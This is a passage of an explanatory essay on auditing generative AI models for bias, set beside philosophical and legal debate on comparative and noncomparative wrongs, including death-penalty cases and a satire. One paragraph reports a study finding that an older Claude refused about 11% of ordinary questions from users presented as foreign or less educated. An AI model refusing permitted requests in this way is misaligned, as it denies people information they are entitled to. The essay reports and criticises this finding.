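| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | All four |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | Muslim men and women |
| Personnel memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | None |

An auditor who followed the rule correctly would flag every group if they asked only for stories, and none if they asked only for memos.

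The 5% limit applies to how common the words are, so a model could exceed it without treating any group worse than another. But the choice of prompt also affects the comparison between groups. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 3.5 percentage points in the memos and 11.5 in the workplace incidents. Christian men have the highest rate in the job profiles and the lowest in the memos. Averaging over all four kinds of text hides most of this variation and leaves a gap of 5.1 points between Muslim men and Muslim women.

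A test is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree. The best evidence on this test's reliability comes from a separate run in which the researchers kept the prompts fixed and changed only the seed. The rate for the worst-affected group varied between 9.4% and 12.5%, which is a noticeable spread but much smaller than the difference between stories and memos.

The model may use more stereotypes in stories than in memos. If so, both audits are accurate about the texts they examined, but neither measures the model's fairness in general. The word list could also have inflated the count for stories. It includes "quiet", "emotional" and "traditional", which a storyteller might use to describe an evening, a farewell or a meal. The stories were also longer than the other texts, with more room for such words. Vladimirova and colleagues accept that the differences between the kinds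 of text come from what each prompt asks for. Somebody would have to read the stories to find out how many of the flagged words express a stereotype.

Some of the results also rest on very few texts. The 4% rate for Muslim men in the memos comes from 8 texts out of 200, so three more would have put the rate over the limit. The more random setting raised the rate for Muslim men in stories from 17% to 29%, but lowered it in workplace incidents from 18% to 8%.

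With so many combinations, it is easy to see patterns that aren't there. The researchers suggested that the rate for Christian men described as nurses was high, at 15%, because the model was reacting to men in a job associated with women. But the rate was 13.5% for Christian women described as nurses and only 5.5% for Muslim men, which doesn't fit that explanation.

The experiment shows that the choice of prompt can reverse an audit's result. It covers one small model, two religions and twelve English words, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether larger models vary as much. Vladimirova and colleagues write that their proposals would be less urgent if large studies found stable results across prompts.

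They also tried paired prompts on a model from the French company Mistral. Each prompt said that one of two people, Philippe and Elena, liked birdwatching and the other disliked travelling, and asked the model to guess which was a top manager and which was an assistant. Under the less random setting, the model made the birdwatcher the manager in 25 of 50 replies when the birdwatcher was Elena, and in 21 of 50 when it was Philippe. Under the more random setting, the figures were 13 and 17. The apparent preference switched from Elena to Philippe, but a difference of four replies in 50 could easily be chance in both cases. The model's explanations also conflicted, with one reply describing birdwatching as a local hobby and another as a hobby that often requires travel.

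Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who claims that a generative model is fair should publish a "Fairness Card" listing the prompts, settings, number of runs, scoring method and treatment of refusals. Developers might treat the card as a formality. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could still choose prompts that make its model look fair, but outsiders would know which prompts it had used and could try others.

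### What happens to refusals

When a generative model refuses a request, there is no answer to score, so analysts often drop the case as missing data. This can hide unequal access.

Suppose two groups of people each ask a chatbot 1,000 factual questions. It answers all of the first group's questions and gets 800 right. It refuses 110 of the second group's questions and gets 712 of the other 890 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is 80% for both groups, but the second group receives 88 fewer correct answers.

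*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that an older version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, refused almost 11% of questions from users presented as foreign, less educated and speaking English as a second language. GPT-4 refused 0.03% and Llama 3 refused 1.83% for the same kind of user, so the questions themselves did not make refusal necessary. On certain topics, Claude refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia.

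It matters whether a study compares the people who ask or the people they ask about. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the people asked about. They took 800 requests for harmful text from an existing dataset and replaced the target of each with 41 different groups in turn, which made 32,800 prompts. They sent these to three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1.

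Among religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities with the most refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French had some of the fewest. GPT-4o was an exception to the general pattern in that it showed no statistically significant difference between genders.

Here a refusal protects the group in question, and Taoists got less protection than Jews. A developer could equalise the rates by refusing fewer requests about Jews, but that would reduce their protection without helping Taoists. A high minimum refusal rate for every group would make more sense. Vladimirova and colleagues are wrong to cite this study as evidence that refusals restrict who can obtain information, because Khorramrouz and Levy never varied who was asking, and the requests were for abuse. Vladimirova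 and colleagues' own test of Qwen offers no evidence on the point either, since the model refused at most one request in 800 for any group.

Counting refusals also requires defining them. Khorramrouz and Levy used a separate category, partial refusal, for replies that supplied the demeaning text along with a disclaimer. Counting these replies as refusals would overstate how well the model protected people.

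### Dividing unfairness into three parts

Truong and colleagues think that many tests go wrong before anyone writes a prompt, because their designers skip the stage of explicit definition. They adapt a principle from political philosophy, *fair equality of chances*, which asks the designer to specify three things:

- the harm or benefit that people receive
- the *morally decisive* factors, which can justify a difference in that harm or benefit
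- the *morally arbitrary* factors, which cannot justify one

A system is fair, on this account, if it meets the following condition:

F(.|s, d) = F(.|s′, d)

F is the distribution of the harm or benefit, meaning how likely each amount is. The letter d stands for a level of the decisive factors, and s and s′ stand for any two groups that differ only in arbitrary factors. In words, people with the same level of the decisive factors should have the same chance of each amount of harm or benefit, whatever their group.

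Suppose a coding assistant produces working programs for 90% of requests from experienced programmers and 60% of requests from beginners, regardless of sex. If half of the men who use it are experienced but only a fifth of the women are, and everyone makes the same number of requests, it will work for 75% of men's requests and 66% of women's. The assistant meets the condition if experience is a decisive factor, but fails it if experience is arbitrary, perhaps because women have had fewer chances to learn programming. The disagreement is about which factors d should include, since the formula is the same in both cases.

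Truong and colleagues apply their scheme to three existing tests of stereotyping. One of them, Counterfactual Sentiment Bias, has a model complete the sentence "My friend is a baker and we ..." 50 times, then do the same for an accountant. A second model rates how positive each completion is. In their example, a completion about having "a grand time" scores 0.97, and one about hearing of a friend's problems scores 0.17. The result is the distance between the set of scores for the baker and the set for the accountant.

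In this test the benefit is a positive description, the arbitrary factors are gender, country and occupation, and there are no decisive factors. With nothing under d, the condition for the two occupations becomes:

F(.|baker) = F(.|accountant)

This condition compares whole distributions, so it can detect differences that an average would hide. If every sentence about bakers scored 0.5, while half of those about accountants scored 0 and the other half scored 1, the averages would match but the condition would fail.

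Writing the test out exposes several assumptions. With no decisive factors, every difference in tone counts as unfair, even if a model describes a job less cheerfully because the job has longer hours or worse pay. A designer who thinks working hours can justify a difference would have to compare only jobs with similar hours. A positive score is also probably not always a benefit, because patronising praise can receive one too. And the test sets no threshold for how large a distance must be to matter.

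Truong and colleagues do not claim to settle such questions. Designers still have to choose which harms to measure, how much difference to tolerate, and which factors are decisive. A paid subscription looks like a fair reason for better service, but it can exclude poorer users. The researchers recommend consulting the people affected, but accept that members of the same community may disagree. The scheme can make the disagreement easier to locate. For example, two people who reach different conclusions about the coding assistant can see that they differ over experience rather than the arithmetic.

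The condition also covers only relative treatment, so a chatbot that insulted everyone equally would meet it. Truong and colleagues limit their scheme to uses that are otherwise ethically acceptable. They write that fairness analysis can be "secondary or irrelevant" where the use itself is the problem, as with sexually explicit images of individuals.

### Testing decisions that the developer did not permit

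In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic measured discrimination in decisions that the company did not allow its customers to automate. They used a language model to write 70 questions that somebody might ask an AI system about another person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, make a job offer or grant parole. "Yes" was always the better answer for that person. The researchers filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which made 9,450 versions, and recorded how likely Claude 2.0 was to answer "yes".

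The discrimination score compares groups using *log odds*. If p is the probability of "yes", the odds are p/(1 − p), and the score is the difference between the natural logarithms of two groups' odds. The comparison group was 60-year-old white men. A score of 1 means the odds are about 2.7 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%, or a 90% chance to 96%. This scale keeps a group's advantage visible even when nearly everyone already gets a "yes".

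Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. When the researchers replaced explicit labels for race and gender with names that suggested them, the preferences became much smaller, and the preference for Black people was no longer statistically significant. The researchers took no position on whether a developer should correct preferences for historically disadvantaged groups, a question that depends on one's view of affirmative action.

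The direction of these results stayed the same when the researchers rewrote the questions in other styles, including bulleted lists and sloppy text full of typos. Emotional wording made the differences larger. The results were more stable than those of Vladimirova and colleagues, but the task was also easier to measure, because a yes-or-no answer resembles a classifier's output and the rewritten prompts still asked for the same decisions.

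Telling Claude in the prompt that discrimination is illegal, or telling it to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15. The new decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones. The test could show whether Claude made similar decisions for different groups, but it could not show whether its decisions about mortgages or parole were good, because the questions had no correct answers.

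Tamkin and colleagues wrote that good results on their test would not be enough to justify using a model in high-risk decisions. At the time, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned businesses from using its models to automate decisions about credit, employment and housing, and from using them for parole or sentencing. Measuring discrimination in such uses still made sense because customers may break the rules and other developers may have different ones. But a prompt that nearly removes the disparity could make a forbidden use look safe.

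The ban on some of these uses lasted less than a year. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, allowed customers to use its models in decisions about loans, hiring and housing if a qualified professional reviewed each decision and the customer disclosed the use of AI. It still prohibited their use in parole and sentencing decisions. The policy does not mention the discrimination tests, so they may have had nothing to do with the change.

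The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* keeps this division. Decisions about credit, jobs, housing and public benefits must be reviewed by someone with the authority to change them, and the person affected must be told that AI played a part. Customers may not use the models to suggest whom to investigate, arrest or sentence, or to make intimate images of people without their consent. The policy forbids discriminatory practices, but its special requirements for high-risk decisions do not include measuring disparities. They rely heavily on human review, and Tamkin and colleagues had warned that human review alone was not a sufficient safeguard because people tend to defer to automated advice.

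Published tests are often less informative than the one from 2023. Vladimirova and colleagues reviewed several developers' technical reports and found that the GPT-5 report (2025) mentions a test on BBQ, a standard set of questions about social stereotypes. The Gemini 3 Pro report (2025) emphasises safety and review processes, and the report for DeepSeek's third model (2024) contains little or nothing about bias. A bank that wanted to assess borrowers with one of these models could not learn from such reports how the model would treat them.

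Anthropic's current policy can also lead to disparities in who has to wait for a decision. Customers may grant a public benefit or pay an insurance claim in full without human review, but a person must review a refusal. Suppose a model immediately approves 80% of valid claims from one group and 60% from another, and reviewers correct every mistake. Everyone with a valid claim eventually gets paid, so a comparison of final decisions shows no gap, but 40% of valid claimants in the second group have to wait, compared with 20% in the first.

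## Wrongs of unequal treatment and wrongs that need no comparison

If two people have equally valid claims to a benefit and one waits twice as long for the money, that person's complaint depends on how the other was treated. If the benefits office pays neither of them, each has a complaint that would stand even if the other did not exist. Joel Feinberg's 1974 essay "Noncomparative Justice" sets out this distinction. A *comparative wrong* is treating someone worse than others without good reason, while a *noncomparative wrong* is denying someone what they are owed, however others are treated. Equal results therefore fully answer a comparative complaint but do not address a noncomparative one.

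### Pies, honours and prison sentences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* illustrates the difference with a pie. Normally, the size of John's fair slice depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie and on the principle for sharing it. But if somebody has promised John the whole pie, the promise settles what he can claim, however many others there are. In a review for the law journal Jotwell, Aziz Huq draws a similar contrast between a professor who grades on a curve, so that each mark depends on the rest of the class, and one who marks every paper against a fixed standard.

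Some of Feinberg's clearest examples come from punishment. Avraham and Statman (2013), in *More on the Comparative Nature of Desert*, quote his remark that punishing an innocent person wrongs that person "even if the guilty party were also punished". The table shows what a judge might do with two defendants when anyone guilty of the crime deserves five years in prison.

| Defendants | Sentences | Comparative justice | Noncomparative justice |
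|---|---|---|---|
| Both innocent | Five years each | Treats them alike | Wrongs both |
| Both guilty | Ten years each | Treats them alike | Wrongs both |
| One guilty, one innocent | Five years each | Treats unlike cases alike | Wrongs the innocent one |
| Both guilty | Five years for one, nothing for the other | Treats like cases differently | Gives the prisoner what he deserves |

Comparing sentence lengths would reveal a difference only in the last row, which is also the only row where nobody gets more punishment than he deserves. Whether the judge has wronged the prisoner in that row is a harder question, which philosophers have debated mainly when discussing the death penalty.

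The two kinds of wrong usually call for different remedies, as Hellman argues in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* (2016). If a judge may choose any sentence between five and ten years, and gives five to one offender and ten to an equally guilty one, changing either sentence can remove the inequality. If the law entitles an offender to a five-year sentence and the judge imposes seven, only reducing it to five corrects the wrong. Simons (2016), in *Discrimination Is a Comparative Injustice*, accepts this but thinks it is too simple. The US Equal Pay Act deals with a comparative wrong, yet it forbids employers to comply by cutting anyone's wages. And there may be more than one way to satisfy a noncomparative right, for example when any sentence between three and five years would be just.

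Comparative and noncomparative justice can also conflict. Suppose several candidates equally deserve an honour from a university, but the university is not allowed to honour them all. Honouring some of them would treat equals unequally, while honouring none would treat them all alike but give each one less than they deserve. Most people would probably give out the honours, which suggests that equality does not always take priority.

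### Whether a deserved punishment can be unjust

In 1972 the US Supreme Court's *Furman v. Georgia* decision in effect invalidated almost every death penalty law in the country. Dolinko (1986), in *How to Criticize the Death Penalty*, explains that only two justices, Brennan and Marshall, concluded that execution was always unconstitutional. In 1976 the court let executions resume, reading *Furman* as forbidding only procedures that created a substantial risk of arbitrary death sentences. This gave opponents of the death penalty a legal reason to concentrate on how courts chose who would die.

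The best-known philosophical reply to them came from Ernest van den Haag, a professor of jurisprudence. In *The Ultimate Punishment*, van den Haag (1986) wrote that "guilt is personal", so the only relevant question about an execution is whether this person deserves it. If a state executed guilty Black people and spared guilty White people, or chose whom to execute by lottery, those who died would still have received what they deserved, and the injustice would lie in sparing the others. A more equal distribution would be no more just to the people executed. Van den Haag accepted that such discrimination would violate the Constitution, but his claim was about justice, and he thought that punishing some of the guilty was better than punishing none for the sake of equality.

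Dolinko tests this view on three imaginary societies. One imprisons all its murderers, another executes the Black ones and imprisons the White ones, and the third decides between death and prison by rolling dice. Most people would prefer the first society, but by van den Haag's argument it is the worst, because no murderer there gets the deserved punishment. Van den Haag can escape this serious objection only by insisting that a state *must* execute murderers, whereas many supporters of the death penalty think only that it may.

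Nathanson (1985), in *Does It Matter if the Death Penalty Is Arbitrarily Administered?*, had given two replies to an earlier version of van den Haag's argument. According to Avraham and Statman, in one he uses the example of a state that executes people for murders committed on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and imprisons them for murders committed on other days. Each of the condemned may deserve to die, but they are executed rather than imprisoned because of the day of the week, which is irrelevant to their crime. Nathanson considered this unjust because the justice of a punishment depends partly on how the state treats other offenders.

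The other reply concerns mistakes about who deserves to die. Nathanson argued that executions should stop because the legal system sorts murderers too unreliably for anyone to be confident that those it executes deserve it. Van den Haag's insistence on personal guilt does not answer this, because it assumes that the people sentenced to death deserve it. Charles Black, a legal scholar whose work Dolinko discusses, gave the example of "premeditated" murder. The law often reserves death for such murders, but courts routinely tell juries that premeditation can take only an instant, so the term barely distinguishes one killing from another. In this argument, uneven sentencing is evidence that the state executes people who do not deserve it, which is a noncomparative wrong.

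Supporters of the death penalty answered that all punishment is somewhat arbitrary, so Nathanson's reasoning would also require abolishing prisons. He replied that death is far more severe than any other penalty and, unlike punishment in general, seems unnecessary for public safety.

Avraham and Statman reject the weekday argument. They imagine a prison with room for one more inmate and a judge who tosses a coin to decide which of two equally guilty people, Adam or Eve, will go there. Adam loses, which they consider bad luck but not an injustice. They would say the same about the Monday murderer if the state had the resources to execute only some of those who deserved it. But a judge who sends Adam to prison out of contempt for his race wrongs him, even if he deserves the sentence. Making people suffer is normally wrong. Deserved punishment is an exception, but they argue that the exception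 does not cover punishment that expresses disrespect.

Hessick (2026) describes a distinction by the legal scholar Dan Markel that helps to locate the disagreement. Markel separated discriminatory decisions, such as those based on race, from arbitrary ones, based on something like the defendant's name, and random ones, made by tossing a coin. Nearly everyone objects to discriminatory sentences. A coin toss is easier to defend, because it gives two defendants the same chance when the state cannot punish both. Arbitrary sentences are the difficult cases. Simons mentions a judge who gives a man a longer sentence because she dislikes his hairdo. The man never had the same chance as other offenders, and he seems to have a good complaint even though people with his hairdo are not an oppressed group.

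Hurka (2014) takes the middle position that what people deserve has both comparative and noncomparative aspects, which leaves the problem of how much weight to give each. Avraham and Statman reject a strict rule that nobody should serve longer than the most leniently treated offender of equal guilt, because one absurdly light sentence would then bind every later court. They favour reducing a sentence that resulted from prejudice, though not necessarily all the way. They see the record of discrimination in American criminal justice as a strong reason to convert the death sentences of Black prisoners to life imprisonment.

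### McCleskey v. Kemp

The Supreme Court faced a version of this dispute in 1987. A Georgia jury had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a White police officer during a robbery. His lawyers relied on research by David Baldus and two colleagues, who examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The table shows the share of defendants who received a death sentence, before any adjustment for the facts of the crimes.

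| | White victim | Black victim | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendant | 22% | 1% | 4% |
| White defendant | 8% | 3% | 7% |
| All defendants | 11% | 1% | |

When the victim was White, Black defendants in Georgia received death sentences almost three times as often as White defendants. The state seems more lenient toward Black defendants in the last column because most of them were accused of killing Black people, and those cases rarely led to a death sentence. Prosecutors contributed to this pattern by seeking the death penalty in 70% of cases with a Black defendant and a White victim, but in only 15% of cases where both were Black.

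Some of these gaps could reflect differences between the crimes, so the researchers adjusted for 39 nonracial factors. The odds of a death sentence were still 4.3 times as high when the victim was White. The effect of the defendant's race nearly disappeared, with odds only 1.1 times as high for Black defendants. The main disparity in Georgia's death sentences was therefore by the victim's race. Van den Haag had already noticed this kind of pattern. He conceded that it left Black victims "less fully vindicated" but emphasised that it spared many Black murderers.

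McCleskey lost five to four. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, assumed that the study was statistically sound but held that McCleskey had to prove that someone had deliberately discriminated in his own case. Courts accepted statistics as proof of discrimination in hiring and in the selection of jury pools. Powell distinguished those cases because each capital jury is different and weighs countless facts about one crime and one defendant. The state also had no practical chance to explain the pattern, since it could not call jurors to account for their verdicts. Because the system depends on discretion, he wanted "exceptionally clear proof" before inferring that anyone had abused it.

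Powell also feared that if the court accepted the argument, prisoners could challenge any kind of sentence, using disparities linked to other minorities, to sex or even to a defendant's looks. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that this reasoning suggested "a fear of too much justice".

Brennan tried to connect the statistics to McCleskey himself. Among cases about as serious as his, 34% of defendants with White victims received death sentences, compared with 14% of those with Black victims. If the victims' race explains the difference, then about 20 of every 34 people sentenced to death for killing a White person in such cases would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. That is 59%, so the victim's race was more likely than not decisive in McCleskey's sentence.

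The figures cannot identify which 20 of the 34 those were. This matters a great deal for deciding whether particular jurors acted from prejudice, but much less for deciding whether Georgia was running an unjust system. A city can know that a polluted well caused most of its cholera cases, and have reason to close it, without knowing which patients drank from it. Powell accepted the study's figures, but his demand for proof about the individual case made it almost impossible to use the study against the system. His worry about remedies was more reasonable, because overturning every sentence in a system with racial disparities would affect far more prisoners than those on death row.

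After he retired, Powell told his biographer, John Jeffries, that he would change his vote in *McCleskey*. Jeffries asked whether he now accepted the statistical argument. Powell said no, and explained that he would vote against the death sentence in any capital case because he had come to think that the country should abolish the death penalty.

### An evenly applied death penalty

Georgia could have closed the gap that Baldus found by executing more people who had killed Black victims. Someone who objected only to the disparity would have no complaint about the result, though they might object to how the state achieved it. Most opponents of the death penalty would be appalled. Van den Haag wrote that most of them would favour abolition even if racial discrimination were impossible, and he was surely right about those who think that no one deserves execution or that the state has no right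 to kill prisoners.

Dolinko calls these *substantive* arguments, as opposed to *procedural* arguments about bias, arbitrariness and error. Campaigners often preferred the procedural kind because arguments about whether anyone deserves to die tend to come down to conflicting convictions. Van den Haag, for example, said that nobody can prove or refute the claim that execution is always excessive, and called it "an article of faith". But Dolinko doubts that procedural arguments are any more objective. People who accept the same figures about racial bias can still disagree about how much bias is tolerable, and their answers will depend partly on how bad they think execution is.

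An opponent of all executions can still honestly cite the disparity as evidence of a further injustice, and courts may act on it when they will not act on the objection to execution itself. But a state might remove the disparity and keep the penalty, and the opponent should then be ready to say that removing the disparity was never enough.

### Whether discrimination is always comparative

In the death penalty debate, unequal treatment and undeserved punishment count as separate wrongs. Hellman argued in *Two Concepts of Discrimination* that discrimination can be understood either way. A law discriminates on the comparative view when it fails to treat people as equals, and on the noncomparative view when it denies someone treatment they have a right to. Many American judges hold, for example, that the state must not take race into account. On that view, a university that considers an applicant's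 race wrongs the applicant, whatever happens to everyone else.

The distinction matters for attempts to reduce disparities. Suppose an employer replaces a test because few Black candidates pass it. Some judges suspect that this is racial discrimination, since the employer acted with race in mind. Hellman replies that the suspicion mixes the two views. In adopting the new test, the employer neither classified anyone by race, which the noncomparative view forbids, nor intended to harm a racial group, which the comparative view condemns. Simons agrees that the employer may replace the test, but he thinks arguments from the two views can sometimes be combined.

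Simons's main objection is that discrimination means drawing unjustified distinctions between people, so the wrong must be comparative. A White applicant who opposes affirmative action is upset about losing a place to a minority applicant with the same qualifications. "Take away that disadvantage and the complaint evaporates," Simons writes. He then imagines a case where the state uses race and nobody loses by it. The tax authority makes Black people file by 1 April and White people by 15 April, and swaps the dates every year. He finds this troubling, but he thinks the best explanation is America's history of racial inequality, which is a comparative concern.

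In *Defending Two Concepts of Discrimination*, Hellman replies that Simons conflates three things: how people phrase a complaint, what makes the treatment wrong, and what deeper value explains why it is wrong. She accepts that people nearly always phrase complaints about discrimination as comparisons, but argues that the comparison may draw attention to the treatment without being what makes it wrong. The deeper value also does not determine whether the wrong is comparative. Suppose a legislature fixes the sentence for a crime at five years to reduce racial disparities. An offender who gets seven years has a noncomparative complaint, because he was entitled to five, even though the purpose of the rule is equality.

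Hellman's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but Simons raises a further difficulty. Race can affect a decision only if it gives some people an advantage over others, so one apparently has to compare people to know that the right has been violated. A defender of the noncomparative view could reply that identifying any cause requires a comparison, which need not be part of the wrong itself. To find out whether poison killed a man, for example, a doctor has to ask what would have happened without it, yet poisoning is not a comparative wrong.

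None of this shows that people have a right to have their race ignored, and neither Hellman nor Simons thinks the Constitution is best read that way. Their debate does show that the wording of a complaint is a poor guide to what would remedy it.

### Three hard cases

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors deceived the men about their illness and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. Adding 400 White men on the same terms would have removed the racial disparity but doubled the number of victims. The deception and the lack of treatment wronged each man regardless of how anyone else was treated. Choosing only Black men was a further, comparative wrong, and racism helps to explain why officials let the study continue for 40 years.

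A rule can also wrong people when it applies equally to everyone. Simons imagines a dictator who, on a whim, requires the whole country, himself included, to stand still for an hour every day. Everyone has a complaint, even though nobody is treated worse than anybody else. Real rules of this kind often have worse motives. Virginia used to punish both partners in a marriage between a White and a Black person, and defended the law by arguing that it treated the two races equally. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) because the law existed to maintain White supremacy.

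*The Injustice of Discrimination* (Knight, 2013) discusses a similar example by the philosopher Sophia Moreau. A country lets restaurants turn customers away because of their religion, as long as every area has thirty restaurants for Christians, thirty for Jews, thirty for Muslims and so on. Everyone has the same number of places to eat, but most people would still call this unjust discrimination. Jonker (2019) argues that the usual comparative test can also hide discrimination against people because of who they associate with. For example, an employer might dismiss anyone who marries a person of another race, and dismiss equal shares of Black and White employees.

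At least one of these wrongs is comparative, even though none of them leaves anybody with less than anybody else. Virginia's law treated Black people as inferiors whom White people should not marry, so it failed to treat people as equals even if the penalties were the same. Simons makes a similar point about a city that closes its public swimming pool to everyone because it does not want Black and White residents to swim together. This levelling down removes the difference in access, but the racist reason can still make it a comparative injustice.

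The remaining case is a benefit that nobody should have. Suppose a corrupt official lets White landlords skip fire inspections and makes Black landlords pay for them. The Black landlords have a sound comparative complaint, because the official has put them at a business disadvantage. But they have no right to skip the inspections either. If the official extended the favour to every landlord, the disparity would disappear and more tenants would live in dangerous buildings. The tenants have a noncomparative complaint, and anyone who compared only the landlords would overlook it. The right remedy is to inspect every building, which leaves the White landlords worse off but takes away nothing they were entitled to.

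### What a difference between groups can reveal

These cases suggest what a comparison of outcomes between groups can detect, even with perfect data.

| Wrong | Example | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative, with unequal results | Harsher sentences for killing White people | The inequality, but not its cause in a particular case |
| Comparative, with equal results | Restaurants divided by religion | No difference |
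| Noncomparative, done to one group | The Tuskegee study | Who suffered the wrong, but not what made it wrong |
| Noncomparative, done to everyone | The dictator's order to stand still | No difference |

A comparison between groups will also miss comparative wrongs that do not follow group lines, such as the longer sentence given for a disliked hairdo. Some differences, moreover, do not wrong anyone. Avraham and Statman borrow an example from the legal philosopher Elisa Holmes, in which a parent accidentally gives one child less pocket money than another. This breaks a rule that all the children should get the same, but not a rule against discrimination, because the parent had no forbidden reason. If the concern is discrimination, unequal amounts are only a clue that there may have been such a reason.

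A difference in treatment can also be a sign of a noncomparative wrong. If two people with the same record commit the same crime, and one gets five years and the other ten, the court may have misjudged what at least one of them deserves. Comparing the sentences raises that suspicion, but only examining the crime can show which sentence was mistaken, or whether both were.

Many real practices involve both kinds of wrong, partly because a single act can wrong someone in both ways. In another of Knight's examples, three people are stranded on an island where coconuts are the only food. One has two coconuts and gives the spare to a member of his own group instead of dividing it between the other two. The person left out has half a coconut less than a fair division would have given her, which matters if she is starving. She also has less than the person he favoured, and for a bad reason. Knight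 thinks a satisfactory account of unjust discrimination probably has to include both complaints.

Power is another reason why mistreatment that would be wrong whoever suffered it shows up as a disparity. People willing to mistreat others tend to choose victims who cannot easily resist or complain, and in an unequal society those victims often belong to the same few groups.

Being denied something basic can also lower a person's standing in society. Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them, by restricting their freedom to shape their own lives, or by denying them goods they need to be equal members of society. *The Importance of a Pluralist Account of Discrimination* (2020) applies her theory to Alyne da Silva Pimentel, a Black Brazilian woman who died in 2002 after delays in emergency maternity care. A United Nations committee later found that Brazil had failed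 to protect her and that she had suffered discrimination because of her sex, her race and her poverty. She had a claim to prompt treatment whether or not anyone else received it, and making wealthy White women wait just as long would have ended the discrimination without giving her the care she needed.

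## Whether a use must be justified before its fairness is measured

Making wealthy women wait as long as poor women for emergency care would make the harm more equal by harming more women. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019), a satire written as a research paper, takes this idea to its extreme. An invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into a nutrient slurry and sells it as a substitute for foods like butter and hash browns. When it runs short of volunteers, it builds software that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, then picks out those who look over 60 in photographs. Drones collect them for processing.

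### A successful audit

In the story, outside researchers audit the software on 900 images of the company's employees and their relatives. It selects 44.6% of White cisgender men (men whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) and much smaller shares of most other groups. The researchers call the disparity unacceptable. The company's engineers add data on another 3,000 people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and the next audit finds far more equal results. The table shows five of the 30 groups.

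| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Gap between the most and least selected of all 30 groups | 43.9 points | 15.7 points |
| Average of the 30 groups, unweighted | 9.0% | 49.6% |

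The gap shrinks by nearly two-thirds, while the average selection rate rises more than fivefold. If each group had 1,000 members, the software would have selected about 2,700 people before the repair and about 14,900 after it. The audit began with a complaint on behalf of White cisgender men, but the repair leaves their rate unchanged and raises every other group's.

The rates would have been equal if the software had selected nobody, but also if it had selected everyone, so the audit gave the company no reason to prefer selecting nobody.

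The researchers also add explanations and appeals, which critics of fairness metrics often want. The drone tells each person which facts the software considered and allows ten seconds for an objection. Anyone who objects can speak to a human operator, who may reverse the decision. Relatives have 30 days after the death to appeal, and if they win, the company offers them another elderly person at a discount. An appeal can succeed only by showing that the victim was too young or too popular to qualify. Both the appeals and the researchers' plan to compare false positives rest on the assumption that some people are correctly selected, because they treat only certain selections as mistakes.

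Keyes and colleagues state the serious objection in their discussion while pretending to dismiss it. The objection is that the audit treats every moral fault as something better data or procedures can fix, when the real trouble is that "they're making people into sausage". They add that researchers who work with such a company give it scientific approval.

The satire, like the example of a DeepNude that worked equally well on men, shows that demanding equal treatment can make a bad use worse. It is less helpful for judging real systems, because almost everyone already agrees that killing lonely pensioners is wrong, while most disputed systems have a purpose that some people defend. In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the LPE Project, law professor Frank Pasquale discusses a milder example, Kenyan phone apps that make small loans at rates of up to 100% a year.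 If such an app approved fewer women than men, equal approval would put more women into expensive debt. It would also help some women who had no better way to borrow, so the case against equal access is much weaker than in the satire.

### The argument that legitimacy comes first

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, make the argument without the satire. They draw on political philosophy and on *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, the chapter by Barocas and colleagues. The reasoning has four steps:

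1. Anyone who uses an automated system to make decisions about other people holds power over them, and among free and equal people such power needs a justification.
2. Using power fairly does not entitle anyone to hold it.
3. The question of who may hold the power therefore comes before the question of how fairly they use it.
4. People who debate fairness without first establishing legitimacy tacitly endorse the decision maker's power and help to preserve it.

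Stone and Mittelstadt argue that making good decisions does not give someone the right to make them. They give the example of someone with an excellent investment record whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, and would do so kindly and fairly, but still has no right to take it over. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow the philosopher Seth Lazar's distinction between who exercises power, how they exercise it and what they use it for. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency all concern how power is exercised, so even someone who decides perfectly fairly, accurately and efficiently may have no right to decide.

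On a rival view associated with Joseph Raz, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative could. The example of the friend counts against this view, but it depends on the friend being able to make the decision alone. A hundred applicants for one job cannot each decide who gets it, so somebody has to choose. In such cases, choosing more fairly than anyone else seems to be at least part of a good claim to make the choice.

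The argument also covers fewer systems than it appears to. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that power the law has already legitimised needs no further justification, so many lenders, insurers and employers may already be entitled to use automated systems. They are mainly concerned with new power. When courts adopted COMPAS, for example, its maker Northpointe gained influence over who stayed in jail before trial, although nobody had given the company that role. Where a decision maker's power is already legitimate, the argument gives no reason to delay measuring fairness.

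### Two meanings of legitimacy

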